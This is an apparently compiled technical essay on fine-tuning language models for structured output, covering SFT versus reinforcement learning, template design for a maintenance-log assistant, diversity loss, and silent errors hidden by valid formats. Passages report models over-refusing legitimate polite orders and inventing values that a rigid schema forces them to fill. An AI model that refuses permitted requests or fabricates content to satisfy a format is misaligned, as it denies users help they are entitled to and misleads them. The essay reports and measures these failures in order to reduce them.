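The log assistant's template has only four fields, so it is much closer to the two-field schemas than to Fan's. Its weakness is the order. "Answer" comes first, so a model without a hidden scratchpad has to name the reason for the stop before it has written anything about the evidence. One solution is to add a short evidence field and move the answer down:

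```
Evidence: Line 19 records vibration over the limit and a stop on
  17 March. Line 23 records a new bearing on 21 March.
Source line: 19
Not established: The cause of the vibration. The log records a
  bearing order but no inspection.
Answer: The pump stopped because its vibration went over the limit.
Confidence: High
```

The model now compares the relevant entries before it picks a line, and writes what is missing before it answers. If it has just written that the log does not give the cause of the vibration, it should be less likely to blame a worn bearing. None of the studies tested this order, so the developer should compare it with the original. Technicians will usually want the answer first, but software can move it to the top of the screen and hide the evidence field. The exemplars should still follow the order in which the model writes the fields.

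The original four fields can stay if the model reasons in a scratchpad or a second pass handles the formatting. The extra reasoning field takes less compute than a second pass, but each exemplar takes longer to write, and the model may fill the field in as a formality. A line or two for each relevant entry is enough. Fan's schema shows the problem with also requiring a restatement, a list of pitfalls and an alternative method for every question.

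Some fields can be more rigid than others. "Source line" should accept only line numbers that exist in the log, or "None", and "Confidence" should accept only its three values. "Evidence", "Not established" and "Answer" should take free text. The "Not established" label should always appear, so that technicians know where to look, but the instructions should allow the model to write "Nothing relevant" there. If they require a gap every time, the model will have to invent one when the log answers the question completely.

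Moving the answer down creates a new risk, because a response that reaches the token limit will now lose its answer first. The developer should set the limit well above the length of the longest exemplar and count how many responses reach it. In Fan's experiment, that count would have revealed most of Haiku's problem before anyone attributed it to the format.

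## Writing exemplars that carry over to new cases

Even a few hundred exemplars cover only a small part of what technicians will ask, so the model has to apply the template to new cases. How well it does this depends largely on how varied the exemplars are. A model trained with SFT under one fixed instruction may ignore any other instruction. Varying the instructions during training largely prevents this. Writing out the reasoning in exemplars helps with harder problems. Neither technique shows the model when to abandon the template, so a few exemplars need to include cases where it should.

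### Four kinds of new case

| Kind of new case | Example for the log assistant | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| New content, same format | A question about a compressor that appears in no exemplar | Fill in the template from the new entries |
| Reworded instructions | The prompt now calls the "Source line" field "Log line" | Use the new label |
| Harder problem | Three entries together explain a stop, and one corrects another | Fill in the template after more reasoning |
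| Template does not fit | A technician asks for an email to the bearing supplier | Write the email without the fields |

A model can handle one kind of new case and fail at another. When Raghavendra and colleagues checked whether models had learned a maths format, they used new problems but asked for the same format as in training, so their test covered only new content.

### What happens when the instructions change

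The best-known evidence against SFT is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed a rule in the prompt. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north", but had to give turns such as "left" in the test.

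Every run started from a model that had already had some SFT. The researchers then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, using equal compute for each. The table gives scores under the changed rule, as the share of games won or of correct navigation steps.

| Task | Starting model (%) | After more SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
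| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT also did badly when the rules stayed the same but the content was new. When the model trained on black cards and played with red ones, more SFT lowered its score from 23.6% to 13.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 41.2%.

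Part of the advantage of reinforcement learning came from using a checking program that gave the model feedback and let it try again. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning improved the score under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round.

Chu and colleagues also found that they needed SFT before reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. However, reinforcement learning could not repair a model that had settled firmly on the training rule after too much SFT. This is a reason for developers to use only enough SFT to establish the format.

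### Why varied instructions help

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and traced much of it to the training prompts. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A search program supplied 3,981 exemplars, each a position on a small grid with the correct next move. The training prompts always used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves, but the test prompts used other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

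After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the original puzzles and none of the renamed ones. The model may not have really learned to play, or it may have learned but kept using the old names. To find out which, the researchers built "fake environments", in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words. The model scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles and was ignoring the instruction about how to write the moves.

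Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed prompt. If the names of the moves never change during training, the model can predict every exemplar correctly without reading the names. It learns to attend to the parts of the prompt that vary, such as the position of the boxes, and to ignore the rest.

Their remedy was to draw four random words for each exemplar and use them as the names of the moves, in both the prompt and the answer. In separate runs, they also replaced bare answers with worked reasoning followed by the answer. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

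| Training | Original (%) | Numbered moves (%) | Random symbols (%) | Larger grid (%) | Two boxes (%) | Larger grid and two boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Answers, varied names | 91 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| Worked reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

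Varying the names almost eliminated the failure on renamed moves, and success in the fake environment fell to zero. It didn't help with the harder puzzles, where scores dropped slightly. Worked reasoning helped most when there were two boxes, and combining the two methods did best in every column. Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were similar.

In the card game, variation alone did not prepare the model for card values outside the training range. Lin and colleagues varied the values of the jack, queen and king during training, but never above 10. With exemplars that contained only answers, this raised Qwen's success from 23% to 71% when all three cards counted as 5, a new rule within that range. Success stayed at 7% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. On that rule, adding worked reasoning raised success to 86%, and reasoning with varied rules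 raised it to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. A log assistant trained on five wordings of "Source line" may therefore cope with a sixth, but not necessarily with an instruction to cite a range of lines if every exemplar cites only one.

The fixed prompt does not explain every failure. Qwen scored only 1% in the fake version of the card game, so it was not just applying the old rule. The scores in the table are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests. Their reinforcement learning baseline was sometimes weak, and Llama trained with it solved only 43% of the original puzzles. The results show that good exemplars can prevent the collapse Chu and colleagues found, but not that SFT is generally as good as reinforcement learning.

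For the log assistant, varying the labels takes almost no work, since a script can rename a field in the instruction and the exemplar together. Worked reasoning takes more effort to write, but the "Evidence" field proposed in the previous section already supplies some. An engineer who writes out how lines 19 and 23 relate shows the model a method it can use on a longer log.

### Where the exemplars come from and how many there are

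More exemplars can also help SFT catch up with reinforcement learning, according to Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They argued that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data, since a model makes several attempts at each question in reinforcement learning but usually trains on only one solution in SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised its average on these from 33.8 to 43.8. They then gave SFT progressively more of what reinforcement learning had used.

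| SFT data | Approximate number of examples | Average on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per question | 15,000 | Well below reinforcement learning |
| One correct solution per question that the model solved during reinforcement learning | 10,000 | Somewhat better, still below |
| As many correct solutions as reinforcement learning produced | 39,000 | Slightly below |
| As many attempts as reinforcement learning made, right or wrong | 138,000 | About equal |

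The set of 10,000 did better than the larger set of 15,000, which also had questions the model never solved during reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues suggest that training a model to imitate solutions beyond its ability can hurt. The largest set included about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers but still improved the results, perhaps because many of the steps in those solutions were right. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that wrong solutions can still teach a way of reasoning. A log assistant's exemplars should still have correct line numbers, because the line number is a large part of what the model has to get right.

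With one solution per question, solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B carried over less well than those from the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with reinforcement learning. The best mixture took 70% from the Qwen2.5-7B model and 30% from Qwen3-14B. At 138,000 examples, a 90:10 mixture did better than reinforcement learning itself. Exemplars close to the model's own way of writing seem to carry over best, as long as some come from elsewhere. That may favour having engineers edit the model's drafts rather than write every answer from scratch, although this study included no edited answers.

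Larger sets also contained more rare solution methods. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods in each solution, and found that models trained on larger sets used the rare ones more often on new tasks. To explain why this helps, they analysed a one-layer model in which each question has $K$ correct answers, one common in the exemplars and the others rare. After SFT, the model almost always succeeds on new cases that need a particular answer if that answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the question's exemplars. If it made up at most $1/K$, the model succeeds no more than half the time. With $K = 100$, the two thresholds are about 22% and 1%, but these figures are only illustrative because the theorem is about large $K$.

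Because the thresholds are shares of the exemplar set, writing extra exemplars for a rare case would help it reach them, while adding more exemplars in the same mix would not, on average. A developer who can obtain only about 90 exemplars cannot use a recipe that needs 138,000, but can still include more than one exemplar of a type of question that comes up once a month.

All three studies compare SFT with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, so none measures what human comparisons would add. People also wrote few, if any, of the exemplars. Lin and colleagues took bare answers from search programs, and took worked reasoning from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Most of the data in Hou and colleagues' best mixture also came from such a model. Both groups therefore needed reinforcement learning to produce their SFT exemplars, and exemplars written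 by engineers may carry over better or worse.

### Preference training on unfamiliar prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT directly with training on human preferences. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with their summaries as SFT exemplars. They then applied RLHF to the SFT model, using about 64,000 human comparisons. They tested the models on summarising news articles, with GPT-4 as the judge.

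RLHF did better than SFT on both Reddit posts and news, but both methods' performance dropped by about the same amount from Reddit posts to news. In a second experiment, on following general instructions, RLHF again did better throughout. Its advantage clearly grew only in the hardest test, where each prompt contained several steps that built on one another.

The reward model may explain why the comparisons stayed useful. It agreed with people's choices on 75.8% of pairs of Reddit summaries and 71.6% of pairs of news summaries, so it could judge the unfamiliar news summaries almost as well as the familiar Reddit ones. But the RLHF model was trained on everything the SFT model was, plus the comparisons, so the study is good evidence only that adding comparisons improves summaries. It provides weak evidence about format because it did not measure whether either model followed a template.

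A later experiment tests format much more directly, although it used machine-made pairs and a model that reads images. In *Metis-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to put its reasoning between "think" tags and its conclusion between "answer" tags. Both responses in each pair reached the correct answer, but the rejected one broke the format, for example by leaving out a pair of tags. They trained one model on these pairs with DPO and another on only the preferred responses with SFT. They then changed the prompt to ask for "cot" and "response" tags instead.

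Models trained with SFT learned the original tags fastest but did poorly with the new ones. Those trained with DPO learned more slowly at first but did better with the new tags. The best combination was DPO with an added SFT term, which also prevented the displacement problem described earlier, in which the preferred responses become less probable during training.

Differences in the training pairs and starting models may explain why this result differs from that of Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that comparisons without SFT failed to teach a format. Their pairs mostly rewarded correct answers, and their base model barely followed instructions. Chen and colleagues chose pairs that differed in format, and their model already produced the right format about 42% of the time when the prompt asked for it.

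Chen and colleagues also used the same system prompt throughout training, the condition that made SFT fail in Lin and colleagues' puzzles. They did not test SFT with varied tag names, which might shrink or close the gap between SFT and DPO. This seems the most useful experiment yet to be run on the question. In the meantime, a developer can get both benefits with little effort by using a script to vary the labels in the SFT exemplars, then make DPO pairs by deleting or misspelling a label in a copy of each exemplar.

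### Loss of variety

Structured output can make a model's answers too much alike, as the previous section mentioned, and so can training.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found such an effect from chat templates. A chat template, unlike a response template, wraps the prompt in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. When they used a chat template to ask a model for 1,024 random news items, nearly all were about science. When they gave only the instruction, the topics ranged across sport, health and politics.

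Variety was lower with the chat template in 41 of the 45 combinations of five models and nine tasks. On one story-completion task, the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to the same prompt was 0.20 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing the template's markers with plain words such as "User" and "Assistant" restored only part of the lost variety, as did telling the model to be creative.

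Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model in several ways. Mixing different chat templates did not restore variety, presumably because they all share the same structure of labelled turns. Training on plain instructions with no markers restored much of it on some tasks. On factual questions, for instance, the distance between responses was 0.50 with one chat template, 0.45 with a mixture and 0.72 with plain instructions.

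However, removing the markers only when using the model made it worse at following instructions. A model trained with the chat template scored 0.31 on IFEval with the template and 0.16 without it. The mixture of templates scored 0.53, so it improved instruction following but not variety. The log assistant's software should therefore wrap prompts in the same markers during training and use, and the developer should vary the instructions inside them.

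Preference training can narrow answers as well, and there is a mathematical reason for it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives what RLHF and DPO converge to when people disagree. Suppose there are two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, and a share $p$ of people prefer $a$. The ideal trained model then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

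Suppose $a$ is "No inspection recorded", $b$ is "The log mentions no inspection", and the reference model writes each half the time. If 60% of annotators prefer $a$ and β is 0.1, the ratio of $a$ to $b$ becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The model then writes $a$ about 98% of the time, so a mild preference among annotators can produce a nearly fixed phrase. SFT would roughly preserve a 60:40 split among the writers.

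Experiments only partly agree with the formula. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Variety fell further when they raised the RLHF penalty equivalent to β, although under the formula a larger β should preserve variety. The formula describes a model at the exact optimum, which real training may not reach.

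SFT can instead be the main cause of lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, after which it had only 36% of the base model's variety on school maths. Instruct lost most during DPO. The paper suggests that the difference comes from the breadth of the SFT data. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the average number of plausible next tokens was slightly higher after DPO than after SFT (1.96 against 1.93), though the gap is too small to matter much.

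Choosing SFT over DPO therefore does not guarantee variety. The log assistant needs to give different answers to different questions, though it does not need sixteen different answers to the same one. A developer can check this by counting how often the same "Not established" entry appears across the test questions and comparing that with how often the engineers' own entries repeat.

### Teaching the model to leave the template

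None of these experiments tested whether a model drops a format that does not suit the request, but Hou and colleagues' results hint that it may not. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, guessing would score a little over 10%. The model that imitated Qwen3-14B's maths solutions scored 1.1%, and the reinforcement learning model scored 45.7%. The first score is so far below chance that the scoring program probably could not find an answer in the form it expected. If so, the model had carried its maths format over to a test that needed another one, and some of the apparent difference in reasoning between the two models was a difference in format.

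The SFT loss makes this likely. Suppose every exemplar opens with "Evidence:". The model can achieve a perfect loss on that opening by always writing it, whether the technician asked a question or wanted an email. The original model may have responded differently to the two requests, but nothing in the training data preserves that distinction.

Now suppose a share $s$ of the exemplars open in some other way. For the choice of whether to use the label, a model that ignores the request can do no better than an average loss of

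$$-(1-s)\log(1-s) - s\log s$$

This is zero when $s$ is 0, about 0.10 when $s$ is 2% and about 0.33 when $s$ is 10%. The model can reduce it further only by using the request to predict which opening comes next, which is what the developer wants it to learn. Even a few departures from the template give the model some training to do this. No study gives the best share, so 10–20% is a guess to test.

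Departures should also differ from one another and resemble ordinary questions in their wording. If every exemplar without the template begins "Please could you", the model may learn to drop the template for polite technicians. The next section describes an ordering parser that refused polite customers. The safest exemplars come in pairs that differ in what the technician wants and in little else:

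| Keep the template | Leave the template |
|---|---|
| "Please could you tell me why P-4 stopped? Thanks!" | "Please could you write to the supplier about the P-4 bearing? Thanks!" |
| "Why did P-4 stop on 17 March?" | "Why did it stop?", when several machines have stopped and the model should ask which one |
| "Was there smoke when P-4 stopped?" | "There is smoke coming from P-4", when the model should tell the technician to follow the emergency procedure |
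| "Who fitted the new bearing?" | "Who should I ask about holiday cover?" |

The last question on the left has no answer in the log, but the template still fits. The "Source line" field should read "None", and the "Not established" field should state that the fitter's name is not in the log. Engineers need clear guidance on this, or some will abandon the template whenever the log has no answer. The software also has to accept plain text, because a parser that treats every unlabelled response as an error would undo the benefit of these exemplars.

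### A training set and test for the log assistant

The earlier budget paid for about 90 exemplars. They could be divided like this, as a starting point that no experiment has tested:

| Exemplars | Number |
|---|---|
| Questions that one log line answers | 35 |
| Questions that need several lines, or in which entries conflict | 30 |
| Questions that fit the template but have no answer in the log | 10 |
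| Requests that do not fit the template | 15 |

The engineers should vary the machines, the log length and the position of the relevant line across the exemplars. If that line always comes near the end, the model may learn to cite late lines without reading them. In the harder cases, they should also write out the evidence fully enough for a colleague to follow.

The developer can write ten versions of the format instruction, use seven in training and keep three for testing. A script makes copies of each exemplar with several versions of the instruction and, in some copies, renames a label in both the instruction and the response. Copies with no format instruction should always have the standard labels. Otherwise the model would learn to choose among labels at random, because nothing in the prompt would indicate which one to write.

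The developer should set aside whole machines or months of the log for the test before anyone writes an exemplar. A random split would put one question about the March bearing failure in the training set and a near-copy in the test set, so the model could pass by memorising the answer.

| Kind of case | Test questions | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| New content | 60 about machines that appear in no exemplar | Right line, supported answer, all labels in order |
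| Reworded instructions | The same 60, with the three unused instructions and some new labels | The same, with the labels the prompt asks for |
| Harder problems | 30 that need more log lines than any exemplar | Right lines and supported answer |
| Template may not fit | 30 requests of types missing from training, and 30 ordinary questions in unusual wording | Leaves the template for the former and keeps it for the latter |

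Engineers need to prepare answers for only the 90 questions on new content and harder problems. At the earlier price of about $10 per answer, for four minutes' work, these would cost about $900, within the $1,400 held back in the budget. The reworded questions reuse the same answers, and the last group needs only a note of whether the template applies.

These numbers are enough to detect serious problems but not rare ones. If a model makes no mistakes on 60 questions, its true error rate could be as high as 5%, at a 95% confidence level. With 30 questions, it could be nearly 10%.

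The developer should run the same test on the original model with the template in its prompt. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, comparison with the starting model revealed the damage from SFT. The developer should also test several saved versions from the training run, because Lin and colleagues found that performance under changed instructions often rose briefly and then collapsed while performance on the original task stayed high. This should be done on a small, separate set of questions, since using the main test to choose a version would inflate that version's final score.

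When the model fails with a renamed label, a script can use the idea of the fake environment to count how many responses used the old label. If most did, the training set needs more varied instructions, which take no extra work to produce. If the responses used the new label but cited the wrong line, the training set needs more exemplars with worked evidence, which take more work. If a test question is moved into the training set after a failure, a question about a different machine needs to replace it.

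## Measuring the errors that a valid format hides

If the log assistant cites line 23 instead of line 19 in a well-formed response, it makes a silent error, which is wrong content in a valid format. A missing label is a visible failure, because the software can reject the response and try again. The most relevant experiment trained models to write pizza orders in six formats. On one model, JSON had the fewest parsing failures but more than three times as many silent errors as plain words.

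### How a format hides an error

A parser, the program that reads the response, checks only its form. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* guarantees required keys and permitted values, but not that the values are true. It advises developers to run their own tests to find the structure that works best.

Required fields can also lead a model to invent values. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models social media posts with the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, then asked how people had reacted. The prompts asked for either free text or one of two JSON formats. One JSON format allowed an answer such as "insufficient evidence" in every field. The other required the model to fill in every field and had no such option. The table gives the share of responses in which the model invented a reaction.

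| Model | Free text (%) | JSON with a way out (%) | JSON without one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5's results clearly show that the format matters, because its answers nearly always noted the lack of evidence when the format left room to do so. Results from most other models show this less clearly because their free-text answers already contained made-up reactions. Haiku has a zero in the last column because it broke the format all 40 times by writing a prose explanation, which a parser would reject.

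Fixed lists give a model the least room to express doubt. In a second test, Usman used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a customer mood from the fixed list in all 20 cases, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that none was available. The log assistant's "Confidence" list has the same weakness, and a fourth value, such as "No answer", would fit questions that the log cannot answer. The exemplars also need to show the model when to use this value, since the open-weight models mostly ignored the option to say that information was missing. Usman did not train any models, so we don't know whether such exemplars would solve the problem.

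Correct values can also end up in the wrong place. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a flat list of records, such as students with their schools and classes, and all the information needed to rearrange it into nested JSON. With 48 records, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% of them in the right place. Misplaced records usually moved whole, so a student could appear under the wrong class with the right name and grade. Enforcing the correct nesting with constrained decoding stopped Gemma from closing groups too early, but most of the affected responses then lacked an entire top-level group. Sorting the input to match the output and writing each record with its full path eliminated the errors for all three models tested.

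### Four possible outcomes

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, sort every response to a test question into one of four outcomes, whose shares add up to 1:

$$A + S + D_{\mathrm{parse}} + D_{\mathrm{refuse}} = 1$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct responses and $S$ is the share of silent errors. $D_{\mathrm{parse}}$ is the share that the software cannot read, and $D_{\mathrm{refuse}}$ is the share in which the model declines a request it should have answered. For the question of why pump P-4 stopped, the outcomes could look like this:

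| Outcome | Example | What the software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Cites line 19 and blames the vibration | Show the response |
| Silently wrong | Cites line 23, or blames a worn bearing | Show the response, unaware of the error |
| Unparseable | Leaves out the "Source line" label | Reject it and try again |
| Refused | Says that the log does not give a reason | Pass the question to a person |

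A schema validity score counts the first two rows together. An accuracy score counts the last three together, although a silent error may do far more damage than a refusal.

### Six ways to write a pizza order

Ahmed and colleagues used the split to test whether the choice of format affects silent errors. Their models turned customers' orders into structured tickets, using a public dataset called PIZZA. A program had generated about 2.46 million training orders, while people had written the 1,357 test orders. The researchers wrote the correct ticket for each order in six encodings that hold exactly the same information. For "i want a pie with pepperoni and extra cheese", the tickets begin or read as follows:

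| Encoding | Ticket |
|---|---|
| Nested brackets | `(ORDER (PIZZAORDER (NUMBER 1 ) …` |
| JSON | `{"orders":[{"type":"p", …` |
| Short brackets | `(P (N 1) (C (Q EXTRA) …`, inside an outer bracket |
| Key=value | `pizza n=1 extra=cheese topp=pepperoni` |
| Symbols | `p 1 +cheese pepperoni` |
| Plain words | `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni` |

They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and LFM2.5-350M, on each encoding. They also varied the number of different orders available for training, from 1,000 to the full set, and repeated every combination with five random seeds, for a total of 300 SFT runs. These are the average results for Qwen with the full set:

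| Encoding | Average tokens | Correct (%) | Silently wrong (%) | Unparseable (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 44.3 | 85.8 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| JSON | 44.1 | 81.6 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Short brackets | 32.3 | 75.2 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Key=value | 22.2 | 85.9 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Symbols | 11.3 | 79.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Plain words | 10.9 | 87.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

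JSON had a higher silent error rate than plain words (14.9% against 4.5%), although it failed to parse less often (0.3% against 4.6%). A developer who looked only at parsing would therefore choose the format with more silent errors. On the smaller LFM2 model, the silent error rates were 19.1% for JSON and 10.0% for plain words.

Plain words produced fewer failures than JSON (12.5% of orders, against 18.4%), and a smaller share of those failures were silent (36%, against 81%). If 81% of the plain-words failures had been silent, about 10.1% of orders would have failed silently. The lower failure rate therefore accounts for a little under half of the reduction in silent failures, and the rest comes from the larger share of failures that the software could detect.

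Shortening the tickets did not by itself improve accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to leave less room for error. Shortening the labels in the nested brackets to single letters lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points. Plain words were more accurate than symbols with the same structure and nearly the same length, by 7.8 points on Qwen and by 5.4 on LFM2, where the plain-words tickets were slightly longer. The gain therefore seems to come from natural wording, perhaps because the model can reuse more of what it learned before fine-tuning. For the log assistant, this is a reason to keep labels such as "Not established" rather than abbreviate them to "NE".

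Negation shows the benefit of natural wording most clearly. A plain-words ticket keeps the customer's wording, such as "no onions", whereas the other formats translate it into a symbol or a special construct. On Qwen, negation errors made up 34% of JSON's silent errors and affected about 5.1% of all orders, compared with 0.2% with plain words. Negation therefore accounts for nearly half of the difference in silent errors between the two formats. Most of the log assistant's "Not established" entries contain a negation, so a developer should check them separately.

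Plain words still caused mistakes, most often in the number of pizzas or drinks. A companion paper, *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026), describes a web page that runs the plain-words model. It shows two tickets that parsed but got the order wrong. One merged two pizzas into one and listed "small" as a topping, and the other left out a Coke.

The gap between the formats was largest when the training orders were least varied. With 1,000 different orders, Qwen's silent error rate was 25.1% for JSON and 5.6% for plain words. With 10,000, the JSON rate fell to 14.6%, but it did not improve steadily with more variety after that. No run trained on more than 64,000 examples, so the larger sets added variety without adding training. Even the smallest set had over ten times as many different orders as the 90 exemplars planned for the log assistant.

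These results come from one narrow task, training exemplars written by a program, and two models with fewer than a billion parameters each. JSON may also have had a slight disadvantage on Qwen, because the best learning rate for JSON was the lowest one tried, and an even lower rate might have worked better. That seems unlikely to close a gap of more than 10 points, and the difference in silent errors between nested brackets and plain words held for both models at every training set size.

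### Training a model to refuse

A model trained only on pizza orders turned the input "hehe hehe" into a pizza order. Ahmed and colleagues therefore filled 30% of every training set with inputs that the model should refuse, including chatter, gibberish, and orders with something off the menu. If any part of an input was not a pizza or drink order, the model had to refuse all of it. In the plain-words format, it refused by writing a question mark.

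This worked well on 614 new inputs with words that weren't in the training data. Qwen refused 95.9% to 99.0% of them, depending on the format, and LFM2 refused 97.2% to 98.3%. The hardest cases were real orders with one unknown word.

However, the models also refused 2.1% to 10.1% of the real test orders. Many of the refused orders contained greetings, thanks or stories, such as a customer explaining that friends were coming over. With plain words, Qwen refused 6.1% of orders that included a greeting, "please" or "thanks", compared with 2.6% of the others. The program that generated the training orders never used polite language, so the model had learned to treat it as a sign that the input was not an order.

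More polite training orders would probably help, as would refusals written in the same style as real orders, but the researchers tested neither. They also included refusals in every run, so their results do not show how training on refusals affected accuracy on ordinary orders. A developer should measure refusals on ordinary orders as well as on inputs the model should refuse, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the 614 inputs it should refuse.

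### What the errors cost

The four outcomes make it possible to compare formats by cost. Suppose a silent error costs $20, because the kitchen has to remake the order, and a visible failure costs $1, because the customer has to repeat it. Both prices are invented. With JSON on Qwen, 1,000 orders produce 149 silent errors and 35 visible failures, so the cost is 149 × $20 + 35 × $1 = $3,015. The same calculation for three other formats gives:

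| Encoding | Silent errors | Visible failures | Cost per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 149 | 35 | $3,015 |
| Key=value | 116 | 26 | $2,346 |
| Symbols | 83 | 121 | $1,781 |
| Plain words | 45 | 80 | $980 |

Key=value tickets were correct 6.2 percentage points more often than symbols, but they cost $565 more because more of their errors were silent. A developer who compared these two formats only on accuracy would therefore choose the more expensive one.

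The comparison between JSON and plain words depends little on the exact weight given to each kind of error. Plain words avoid 104 silent errors but add 45 visible failures, so they would be worse only if a visible failure were more than 2.3 times as bad as a silent error. When the model gives no answer, a factory technician can still read the log, but a wrong answer may lead them to replace the wrong part.

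The $1 price assumes that asking again works. A model that always picks the most probable token will give the same broken response to the same input, so the software needs to change the request or pass it to a person. Some customers will also leave if they have to repeat themselves.

### Enforcing a format can make failures silent

Constrained decoding removes nearly all unparseable responses. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured what replaces them in three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. In one condition the prompt only requested JSON, and in another constrained decoding enforced a JSON schema with a single answer field.

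| Measurement | Requested (%) | Enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Correct answer, in any format | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Correct answer in a valid format | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5 | 88.9 |

Enforcing the format lowered answer accuracy by 8.7 points, perhaps partly because an answer-only schema leaves no room for reasoning. The share of answers that were both correct and usable by a program fell by only 1 point, because many of the correct answers in the first column were in broken JSON. The main change was that nearly all the visible failures became silent ones. At the invented prices above, the cost per 1,000 problems would rise from $10,285 to about $17,780.

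These models were very weak at the tasks. They got almost nothing right in two of the five kinds of problem and scored below 40% on true-or-false questions, which is worse than random guessing. A better model would have fewer wrong answers that could become silent errors. Enforcement made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate, because the model had often failed to produce usable JSON without it, although silent errors still rose by 37.4 points. But the accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5-3B fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, and its silent errors rose from 43.6% to 75.2%.

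In one of Ray's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. The output was valid every time, whether the prompt only requested the format or software enforced it. But enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

That drop is weak evidence about structured output in general, because in 102 of the 104 failures with enforcement, only the duration was wrong. Ignoring the duration, 198 of the 200 entries were correct with enforcement, against 191 when the prompt only requested the format. Ray does not establish what went wrong with this combination of model, schema and number field. All 200 requests came from one sentence pattern, which makes them close to repeats of a single test, so the confidence interval for the drop, 36 to 51 points, covers only more requests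 of the same kind.

The calendar result is still a useful warning, because a validity check could not have found the problem, while a breakdown of errors by field revealed it at once. The fix might also be simple, such as a program that compares the entry's duration with the number of minutes requested.

### Larger models have the same gap

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 larger models, with up to 358 billion parameters. Each model received a text, a question and a JSON schema, and had to fill in the schema from the text. The main test had 5,000 questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia. For four of the models, the scores were:

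| Model | Valid JSON (%) | Values correct (%) | Whole response correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 52.6 |
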